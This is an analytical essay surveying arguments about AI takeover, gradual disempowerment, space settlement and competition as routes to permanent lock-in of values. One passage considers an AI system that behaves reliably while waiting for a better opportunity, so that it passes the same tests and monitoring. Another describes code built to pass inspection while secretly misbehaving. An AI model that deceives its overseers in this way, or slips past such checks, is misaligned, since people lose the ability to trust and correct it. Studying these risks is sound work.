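In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims about the period before 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

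| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts at a very advanced level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
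| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Multiplying separate guesses can give a false impression of precision, but it shows where people disagree. Someone who accepted the other estimates but gave the third claim a 4% chance would get a total of 0.5%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a strong reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. Companies and governments could also limit what each system could do, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down, so safety would not depend entirely on its having the right goals. This reply works well against careless or erratic systems, whose faults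 would appear early, but less well against a system that behaves reliably because it is waiting for a better opportunity, since it would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study and reduce. Their argument also assumes that competition will not lead anyone to skip the slow stages.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people adopt them. If AI replaced people in these roles, these institutions would have less reason to serve human interests, even if nobody intended that result.

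The process could reinforce itself. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. It might then pass laws that helped those companies replace more workers, which would weaken citizens further. People would still have votes and legal rights, but fewer ways to punish anyone who disregarded them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of power could become effectively irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

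This would permanently exclude humans from power, but it would not necessarily fix what replaced them. The systems running the world might keep changing as they competed, so the result could lack the stable creed or ruler found in the other forms of tyranny.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already set out grounds for a reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He proposes that if people can build aligned AI, a group of humans could use it to match anything an unaligned system with similar resources could do to gain influence. People who owned a tenth of the world's resources could therefore expect to keep roughly a tenth of the influence, even if they never worked again. Aligned AI advisers could also warn them if an attractive policy would eventually leave them powerless.

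Christiano lists several ways his assumption could fail. For example, unaligned systems might be better at manipulating people, or willing to take risks that would kill humans. Even if the assumption holds, it protects those who already own something. Roughly half of the world's income is payment for work, and many people own little besides their ability to work. Unless governments redistributed wealth before these people lost their bargaining power, they would have almost no resources to copy anyone's strategy. The assumption is therefore a better reason to think that some humans would keep power than that most would.

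### Comparing a dictator's values with an AI's

Carlsmith's final 95% depends on a value judgement. As MacAskill points out, calling AI rule bad in the long run means judging one civilisation worse than another. That judgement is much less obvious if the alternative is a human dictator.

MacAskill expects a dictator's values to be worse than an average person's. People who seek and win absolute power are more likely to have the "dark tetrad" traits of sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He thinks such a ruler would be more likely to cause extremely bad outcomes, such as the torture of enemies for entertainment. A sadist would have a reason to keep victims alive, whereas an AI with strange goals might have no interest in human beings.

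Power would also make a dictator less likely to improve morally. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to others, and a dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing argument. A society with several moral outlooks can also find compromises that serve them all, and rule by one person with one outlook would remove that chance. A bad future still wouldn't be certain, because a dictator could reflect at length or give up power.

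The claim about personality is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from rulers who reached power through purges, civil wars and party intrigue. Someone who took over by controlling AI might be an elected president or a company executive, and nobody knows how closely such people would resemble Stalin. They might be less cruel, but they might also be just as unwilling to hear criticism, which would be enough for MacAskill's argument about moral progress to hold.

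### Reasons for a lower estimate

Sceptics think permanent world tyranny requires too many unlikely things to happen together. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate a substantial fraction of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, which the organisation calls "a tall order".

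Caplan's 5% estimate covers the next thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about a 0.5% chance per century that such a regime will emerge. He expected world government to take centuries to develop, so his estimate for this century was presumably lower still. His 0.1% estimate, for a future in which the number of countries never falls, also covers the full thousand years. Both the 0.5% and the 0.1% depend on political unification being slow or absent.

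Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives a small total only if the steps are largely independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one regime comes to dominate the world this century, and a 10% chance that it then makes its rule permanent. The chance of both is 1%. But if the regime won because it had far better AI than anyone else, it would already have much of what it needed to entrench itself. If that raises the second probability to 50%, the total becomes 5%. Caplan did not consider this connection in his chapter. He feared technologies that would strengthen an existing world state, whereas AI might also help to create one.

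Some people doubt that any regime could be permanent. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* is an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about how an oppressive system could survive for more than a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years. One argument is that heredity disrupts grand plans within a few generations, partly because the children of exceptional people tend to be less exceptional. One reply is that a world government could use genetic engineering to make everyone more docile. Heredity would also not hinder a ruler who did not age or an AI system that copied itself.

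Low probability estimates for totalitarianism don't cover every kind of permanent tyranny. A dictator whose subjects were designed to be loyal, as MacAskill imagines, would not need terror. Rule by misaligned AI might not need an ideology, and gradual disempowerment might not need a ruler. Someone could consistently give Caplan's scenario a probability well below 1% and still think it fairly likely that most people will permanently lose any say over the future.

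## The case that a balance between rival powers could become permanent

The long-run future could become fixed even if nobody ever rules the world. A multipolar order has several independent powers and no authority above them. Such orders have always changed, because powers conquered one another, fell behind or broke their agreements. A multipolar order could last if conquest became too damaging for the attacker to attempt, or if rivals found a way to make a treaty that none of them could break. If neither happens, competition will go on changing the world.

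### When defence is cheaper than attack

Defence dominance means that holding territory or resources costs much less than taking them. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed this as a ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

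The ratio determines how weak a power can be and still survive. If it is 3, a power with just over a quarter of the world's military spending can hold out against all the others combined. If it is 99, just over 1% is enough.

Very destructive weapons can favour defence. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that nuclear weapons protect nobody from a blast, but deter even much stronger states from attacking a country that has them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output might have significant leverage over a coalition with the other 95%. But he adds that if only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world.

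Inventions of this kind ended earlier periods of defence dominance. Cannon could break castle walls, and tanks could cross trenches. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers across the major continents, but the sea protected those on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean until outsiders had ships that could reach them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that this pattern could stop at technological maturity, because there would be no weapons left to invent.

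The same reasoning would make an advantage for attackers permanent. If the last weapons invented favour attack, no later invention will give defenders the advantage, and one power might absorb the others. A permanent balance would also require defence to stay dominant while technology is still maturing, since even a few years in which one power could conquer the rest might end the balance for good.

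### Dividing the stars

MacAskill thinks the settlement of space could plausibly make defence dominance last indefinitely. If the owner of a star system can defend it with few resources, whoever gets there first can keep it for as long as they like. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

That first distribution could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill, citing *Eternity in six hours* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and microscopic robots, which would build local industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

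A rough calculation gives a similar answer for the Milky Way. The energy needed to bring a probe of mass *m* to speed *v* is

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.1, so a one-kilogram probe needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. In about two and a half minutes, the Sun emits enough energy to launch one probe to each of 100 billion stars. If the equipment for slowing down on arrival made each probe a hundred times heavier, the launches would take about four hours of the Sun's output, ignoring losses.

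Capturing that sunlight is the hard part. At humanity's present rate of energy use, about 20 terawatts, launching even the one-kilogram probes would take almost 90 million years. Settlement would take a small share of a power's energy only if that power had already built collectors around the Sun. MacAskill warns that a country or company that seized the unclaimed resources of the solar system could gain about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. For a balance to last, the powers would therefore have to share the solar system's resources before they divided the stars.

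The rule for dividing the stars could matter as much as the balance of power. Suppose three powers are ready to settle the Milky Way. The technological leader has 30% of the world's wealth and 10% of its people. The richest power has 60% of the wealth and 20% of the people, and the most populous has 10% of the wealth and 70% of the people. Suppose also that the stars are auctioned and each power spends the same fraction of its wealth.

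| Rule | Technological leader | Richest power | Most populous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finders keepers | Nearly everything | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Auction | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Negotiated division, equal for each power | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Negotiated division, by population | 10% | 20% | 70% |

"Finders keepers" is so unequal because all the probes start from the same place. If the leader launches a probe to every star ten years before anyone else, and its rivals' probes are no faster, it arrives first everywhere. Rivals that start late can catch up only by travelling faster. Probes that leave ten years late at 90% of the speed of light will overtake probes travelling at 80% after 72 light-years, a tiny distance in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. Nearly everything goes to the first power to launch at close to the highest possible speed, so every power has a reason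 to race.

An auction would avoid the race but make existing inequality permanent. The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to this outcome in the otherwise optimistic scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario's epilogue, the distribution of wealth before AGI turns into permanent property rights over space, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. Those left with little are rich by the standards of 2026, but they are a permanent underclass.

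The outcome of a negotiation depends partly on what each side would get without a deal. A technological leader that expects to win nearly everything in a race has little reason to accept a 10% share. Agreement would be more likely before anyone knew who would lead, or if the leader thought refusing would start a war. MacAskill adds that even a principled method of allocation could rest on a mistaken principle, and the results would be very hard to undo.

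A power with only ten per cent of the Milky Way would still hold around ten billion star systems. Assadi observes that people usually value extra wealth less as they get richer, so rich powers might prefer a secure share to a gamble for everything. But he thinks this is a fact about present human psychology and may not hold for future decision-makers. For example, a power that wanted to fill as much of the universe as possible with its favoured kind of life would value the last billion stars as much as the first.

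Somebody would also have to enforce the division. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal to require every probe to carry a superintelligent AI that stops the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. People also disagree about whether ownership would survive superintelligence. One commenter on the LessWrong post *On owning galaxies* accepts that misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, and that AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth. But the commenter thinks AI may well just follow its developer's specification, and so considers the survival of property rights one of many possible outcomes.

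### Whether anyone could defend a star system

The argument from space settlement depends mainly on whether a power could defend a star system once it had settled there. MacAskill thinks it probably could, but is not confident. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light-years, probably in full view. The defender could keep moving its people and machines at random. It could also surround the system with dust, because hitting even a single speck at close to the speed of light releases an enormous amount of energy. It might also credibly threaten to destroy everything worth capturing.

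Random movement would be a strong defence against lasers. An attacker ten light-years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and its beam takes another ten years to arrive. Over those 20 years, a change in speed of just 10 metres per second could put a space habitat 6 million kilometres from where the attacker expected, about 16 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Planets cannot dodge, and their orbits are easy to predict, so the defence would work much better for a population scattered among mobile habitats than for one that lived on planets.

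The defender might get less warning than MacAskill suggests. A projectile launched from ten light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about five weeks after the light from its launch. A one-kilogram projectile at that speed would carry as much energy as a 130-megaton bomb, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. A power that could send probes to every star could therefore also bombard every planet. A slight push early enough would make the projectile miss, but the defender would have to find a small, cold object in time.

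Conquering a star system would be harder than destroying it. An invading fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, which would probably make it easy to see, and it would face a defender with a whole system's industry nearby. Bombardment would gain the attacker no territory, so it would appeal mainly to a power that hated its rival or feared being attacked. The defender could deter bombardment by hiding enough weapons to strike back.

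Distance helps the defender, so the case for defence dominance is strongest between galaxies, where an attacker's information would be millions of years out of date. It is weaker between neighbouring stars and weakest within the solar system, where every human power will start and light takes only hours to reach the outer planets. A new colony would also be vulnerable at first, because it would begin as a single small probe. Even if mature star systems are almost impossible to conquer, the balance between the powers might break down before they reach that stage.

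### Why rivals cannot simply promise peace

Powers that remained vulnerable to one another could still try to settle their disputes by agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, which is that a state may be unable to assure others that it will keep a bargain once breaking it becomes profitable.

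Assadi illustrates this with two countries that agree the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. If they fight, the first can expect 50 on average and the second 30, so both would do better to divide the territory 60–40. But the larger share makes the first country stronger. If its chance of winning rises to 80%, the second can expect only 10 from a war, so the first can threaten war to take most of the second's remaining share. The second country may therefore prefer to fight now, while it can still expect 30.

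Rapid progress in AI could make this problem worse. A country that expected its rival to have far better AI within two years would have little reason to trust any promise about what the rival would do then, and might attack first.

Assadi considers a remedy that Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. Each country would deposit a large sum and lose it if it broke the agreement. The money would have to be held by someone no signatory controls. The deposit would also have to be worth more than the gain from cheating, and no deposit would be large enough to restrain a country that could take over the world by cheating.

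### Treaties that AI systems enforce

AI might solve the commitment problem by making governments unable to break a treaty. In MacAskill's version, two countries train AI systems to understand and enforce an agreement, and ensure that every military and police AI or robot in both countries is loyal to the treaty. The first country in the example could then take its 60%, and its own army would refuse any later order to seize the rest. The agreement would also bind future governments, as long as the AI systems kept their original goals. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the losses from conflict.

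Each side would need proof that the other's AI systems were loyal. MacAskill hopes that progress in interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, will eventually let inspectors read an AI system's goals. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the system they examined was the one the army used, and that nobody could retrain it after they left. Finally, they would have to rule out secret factories and data centres, because they can't read the goals of a system they never find.

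Assadi describes the Underhanded C Contest, which shows how hard it can be to trust even a short program. Contestants write code that looks innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on a scenario in which two states had agreed to disarm. A detector would compare each object with a genuine warhead and report only "yes" or "no", to protect military secrets. Contestants had to write software that passed every test but later accepted fakes. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with a very small amount of nuclear material counted as a warhead. A state using it could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

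A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but advanced AI may be much harder to inspect than a short program. Assadi doubts that systems like today's neural networks would understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will help transparency more than deception.

A country that let its rival examine its military AI might also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit. The United States faces a similar problem with its nuclear forces, because it is hard to prove that they would survive a first strike without making them easier to target. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, might one day help. Such a proof could confirm that a system had passed a particular test, but the two sides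 would still have to agree on a test for loyalty.

A permanent treaty would also need a very low failure rate. Suppose any of three signatories could wreck the treaty by cheating. The treaty would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if each signatory's yearly chance of cheating successfully were no more than about 1 in 4 million, and the limit would be lower still with more signatories. Strong defence dominance is less fragile in this respect, because one power could collapse or turn aggressive without bringing down the others.

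A treaty enforced by AI systems that could override every national army might amount to a singleton. Assadi notes that the line between a world government and strong cooperation is unclear. Assadi's example is the United States under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, which might count as one state or as many.

### Fixed values within separate blocs

A stable balance of power does not by itself fix anyone's values. MacAskill points out that ideas could still spread between societies whose borders never moved, so he does not count fixed ownership of territory alone as lock-in. Each bloc would also need a way to preserve its own values internally, such as an AI-run constitution or citizens designed to support those values. The result could still count as global value lock-in even if one bloc preserved a religion, another liberal democracy and a third the rule of a party.

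If defence were so dominant that nobody could conquer a totalitarian state, that state could shut out foreign ideas and contact and stagnate without the risk Caplan described, that a more advanced rival would remove it. A permanent balance might therefore protect a tyranny almost as well as a world government would.

Dividing the world among several blocs can keep a mistake in one from affecting the rest. Suppose that whoever founds an order has a 20% chance of locking in terrible values. With a single world order, there is a 20% chance that the whole future is terrible. With three equal blocs whose founders choose independently, the chance that all three are terrible falls to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one is terrible rises to 49%. The expected share of the future that is terrible is 20% in both cases.

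The choice between one order and several therefore depends partly on what people most want to avoid. Someone who most wants a good civilisation to survive somewhere should prefer several blocs. Someone who cannot accept a permanent tyranny anywhere has more reason to prefer a single order, because among several blocs the good ones could not conquer a bad one to free its people. They could offer to pay its rulers to treat people better, but the rulers might then threaten further cruelty to get more.

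The calculation also assumes that the founders make independent mistakes. Blocs that bought their AI from the same developer, or copied the same constitution, could all adopt the same flawed values. If their choices were perfectly correlated, the chance that all three were terrible would return to 20%, and no bloc could offer the others a better example.

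## The case that competition, not choice, will shape the future

If powers can't bind one another by treaty or defend themselves easily, each has to keep up with its strongest rival. Their values may then matter less than what helps them win. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. On this view, no group can lock in its values, because a group that gives up strength for its principles loses ground to groups that don't.

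Assadi's definition of an evolutionary future concerns only how it comes about, so such a future could turn out well. The definition excludes compromises that leave every side partly satisfied, as well as competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, such as elections.

### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people, and they tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. No Stone Age society could decide for all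 the others, and a band that foresaw the malnutrition and refused to farm would only have left more land for neighbours who farmed.

The industrial revolution transformed farming societies in turn, so farming's dominance was not permanent. Assadi suggests two ways competition could have a lasting effect. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people want, so that if their descendants gained the power to choose a future, they would choose one their ancestors would have rejected.

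Many societies today keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, which seems to count against Assadi's view. For example, he says many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers it generally safer and thinks looser rules could strengthen their economies. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back towards subsistence. Second, technology now changes so quickly that a winning practice has little time to spread before the next invention makes it obsolete, but it would have enough time if invention stopped.

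### The arithmetic of selection

Small differences in growth can decide who shapes the future. Suppose one group has 1% of the world's resources and increases them by 2% a year. Everyone else has the other 99%, which grows by only 1% a year because they spend more on things they enjoy. The small group draws level after

*t* ≈ ln(99) / (0.02 − 0.01) ≈ 460 years.

| Years since the start | Faster group's share of all resources |
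|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 230 | 9% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 690 | 91% |
| 920 | 99% |

The starting share matters little. A group that began with a billionth of the world's resources would draw level after about 2,070 years, only four and a half times as long. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson accepts that people may decide they don't care enough to win this competition and would rather enjoy what they have, but he says tendencies like theirs will then make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

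The calculation assumes that the majority does nothing for centuries. A yearly tax of about 1% on the faster group's resources would cancel its advantage. Even without the tax, the majority would have ten times the faster group's resources after 230 years. But the majority would have to act together. If it consisted of 99 separate powers of equal size, each might do better by copying the faster group than by spending resources to restrain it.

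Growth also requires new resources. At 2% a year, the faster group's resources would increase about 10,000-fold in 460 years. If new resources ran out before then, each group's share would stop changing unless one group could take resources from the other.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong defensive advantage could each stop competition from determining the future.

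A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. Existing international bodies mostly cannot use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building weapons, but it cannot make the country stop. A world government would also have to last. Assadi points out that a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

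Independent powers can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves. States have also cooperated to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both problems were much easier than restraining competition in general, because a fisher could see if another boat was in his spot, and no country's survival depended on CFCs. Coordination might become easier if people came to want the same things, perhaps because better evidence settled their disputes about policy or because moral enquiry led them to the same answers.

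A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary, because a group that nobody can conquer can ignore how fast its rivals grow.

If competition is bound to shape the future when all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

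Assadi offers no estimate. As an illustration, if each of these probabilities is 60%, the bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. He would reduce the figure to allow for human extinction or an AI takeover happening first. A 10% chance of that would lower it to about 19%. The figure is only a lower bound because the conditions make choice possible but don't guarantee it. For example, a world government might have the power to stop a harmful race but not use it.

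Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. This overstates the confidence required, because moderate optimism about each condition is enough. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, even if the ones before it have failed, gets a bound of 0.8%. But optimism at every step is hard to justify, because if distrust and secret weapons programmes had prevented a world government, they would probably also wreck treaties.

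### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers how competition might change minds that run on computers. People enjoy humour, art, dancing and friendship for their own sake, but some of these pleasures may have evolved partly because they show off health or intelligence. If an employer could test a digital mind's abilities directly, it would gain nothing by showing them off, and copies that worked all the time might replace copies that took time for these pleasures.

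Bostrom also imagines minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until too little remains in one place to support consciousness. The economy could then be extremely productive without anyone to enjoy the results. Whether this could happen depends on whether consciousness helps a mind work well, which nobody knows.

Such changes could happen much faster than biological evolution because digital minds could copy and modify themselves. Assadi compares the traits they might lose to the feet that whales lost. He suggests that the most productive minds might be those that enjoy their work more, or those that are more afraid of doing it badly. Competition would favour both equally if they got the same amount done, though the difference would be enormous for the minds themselves.

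### Settlers who cannot afford to stop

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how selection might affect settlers spreading from star to star. He assumed that their values vary or mutate, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever reaches it first. He also assumed that settlement continues long enough for the fastest settlers to dominate its leading edge.

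In the model, a colony grows for a while and then launches *N* probes. If *A* probes must set out for one to survive the journey, each colony founds on average

*G* = *N* / *A*

new colonies. Suppose *G* is greater than one at the leading edge. Some settlers could then leave a little earlier or fly a little further, lose more probes, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This can continue until *G* has fallen to one, at which point colonies at the edge put everything they produce into speed and only just replace themselves.

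Settlers would also work hard to make their probes tougher. If the chance of survival falls exponentially with distance, doubling how far a probe can penetrate raises its chance of surviving a given trip to the square root of the original chance. One in a trillion becomes one in a million, and a second doubling makes it one in a thousand. A thousand of the toughest probes would therefore be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

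Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers would use up the resources that allowed fast growth and abandon the rest. If they kept their ancestors' preferences, even those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

Selection has this effect only over many generations. If settlers crossed the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, in hops of ten light-years, the crossing would take about 10,000 generations of colonies. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model with long-range settlement, which uses limited resources and takes few generations. If most probes flew directly from the solar system, the values of whoever launched them would matter much more than any later selection.

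Slower settlers might also take over much of what the first wave left behind. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave travelling at 90% of the first wave's speed would have reached 73% as much space. Hanson acknowledges that his model gives little information about such waves, whose members could have different preferences. The model also leaves out property rights, which he thought would be hard to enforce against probes moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. That assumption would be wrong if every probe carried an AI system that enforced a treaty.

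Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but nothing coordinates life on larger scales, so biologists can use selection to predict behaviour. If our descendants did coordinate on a large scale, his model would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

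### Hanson's reply to MacAskill

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that MacAskill's book conflates two very different ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world and suppress all deviation. Or, without any takeover, long competition in a stable environment could make the fittest values the most common.

Hanson finds the takeover much less plausible than MacAskill does. He argues that immortality doesn't help anyone conquer the world, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete. He also expects artificial minds to change as people and firms do. Software can be copied for ever, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". Hanson doubts that AGI could keep its values separate from the parts of the system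 that change.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks, because programs usually go wrong when the systems around them change or when programmers alter them to meet new demands. A program that runs on unchanging hardware for an unchanging purpose has neither problem. But an AI system that refused all updates might fall behind rivals that accepted them, so Hanson's point is strongest where no single power has ended competition.

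Hanson thinks the only takeover scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close to working is one where a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined. He has long been sceptical of that scenario. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

The two also disagree about what to do. MacAskill would like institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values, and accepts that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks a body with that much power could easily bring about the central domination MacAskill fears. Competition may make values converge in the long run, but Hanson guesses that regulators would do so much faster. He suspects many people want such regulation because they are sure they know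 the best values and fear those values would lose a fair contest, though he credits MacAskill with being less certain.

### Can any long-term goal win?

Competition might favour certain behaviour without favouring particular goals. Assadi traces this reply to Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Christiano, who developed it in 2013.

Shulman imagines two civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. He argues that the first can expand almost as fast as the second if it reaches the most distant galaxies before it starts creating happy lives. Its probes must carry a vast amount of information anyway, and instructions for what to do afterwards might add only a billionth to it. Shulman suggests this might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, which would leave them a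 hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

The expansion of space puts galaxies beyond some billions of light-years permanently out of reach, so the race must end. If it could go on forever, even that delay would eventually be decisive. The happier civilisation might also burn whole star systems to gain speed early on, but it would have no reason to burn the last ones it reached.

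Christiano argues more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future has reasons to survive, gather resources and guard against attack, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. He thinks history has looked different for two reasons. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them a direct desire for food and offspring. People also cannot choose their successors' values, and even a charitable foundation has to hire staff with their own views. Artificial minds that planned far ahead and passed on their goals exactly would have neither limit.

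Selection would still change which values prevailed, because it would favour patience. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, but patient investors spend 1% of it each year while others spend 3%. If patient investors start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half after about 230 years. Christiano expects people who mainly want things for themselves in the near future to lose most of their influence this way. He is fairly optimistic about those who remain, because he thinks people's long-term preferences resemble the moral views they profess.

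However, a patient tyrant can save for the future just as a patient altruist can. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three premises it finds in Christiano's argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

The reply also assumes that settlers can expand for billions of years without coming to value expansion for its own sake. Copying errors need not cause this change in digital minds, but learning and deliberate redesign might. The reply further assumes that the settlers will be safe once they stop competing. If an attacker could still take their galaxies, they would have to keep devoting resources to weapons instead of happy lives. Assadi therefore discusses the reply as a case of defensive advantage, so it may not help if attackers always have the advantage.

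Shulman's argument applies much better to goals about the final result than to principles about how to behave during the race. A civilisation that only plans to create happiness later loses almost no speed, but one that refuses to use suffering workers must keep to that refusal throughout. If the refusal made it 1% slower, it would be 100 million light-years behind a rival that had travelled 10 billion.

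### Would an unchosen future be bad?

Assadi takes the term "value erosion" from the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, who uses it for the possibility that competition will permanently and drastically reduce what humanity can achieve. By this standard, an evolutionary future could be a catastrophe even if it were good overall, if a far better one had been possible. Assadi acknowledges that evolution largely produced the present world, which contains many good things, but he sees no reason to assume that what spreads most successfully is also best.

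In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a society of brain emulations who copy themselves until competition drives wages down to subsistence, and who spend most of their time working. He thinks most of them would find their lives worth living. Caplan is among the book's critics.

How bad such a world would be also depends on how much value comes from people who deliberately try to create it. Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. If he is right, competition could determine how most resources are used without destroying most of what he cares about. This is less reassuring for people who worry mainly about suffering, because the use of the other 99% might involve a great deal of it.

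Assadi is cautious about trying to prevent value erosion. If competition is powerful enough to override human choices, deliberate efforts to stop value erosion may fail, and trying to stop it through world government would increase the risk of global tyranny.

Whether an evolutionary future counts as lock-in depends on how it comes about. If selection would have led to the same values whatever anyone did, the result is not lock-in, just as moral convergence would not be. If settlers scattered through space while a world government was still a real possibility, their departure would lock in competition itself, but not any particular group's values. If a world government formed only after centuries of competition between digital minds, it might lock in values that the competition had already changed.

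## The case that nothing lasts, and the historical evidence

Besides competition, a simpler reason to doubt that anybody can fix the long-run future is that people have tried for thousands of years, with little success. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Most founders who wrote constitutions for their descendants would not recognise the ones in force today. On this view, whoever builds the first AI-run order will also fail to make it last, and the effects of present choices will fade.

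### How effects fade or cancel

The wash-out objection contains two claims. The first is that the effects of a choice fade because later events undo or outweigh them. The second is that the effects cancel out in any honest estimate, because a choice with huge lasting consequences seems about as likely to make the future worse as better.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes both claims in *The scope of longtermism*, where he argues against a strong form of longtermism. On that view, in a great many decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the far future, because its long-run benefits outweigh anything achievable in the short run. His evidence that effects fade comes from economic history. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the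 most and least damaged areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

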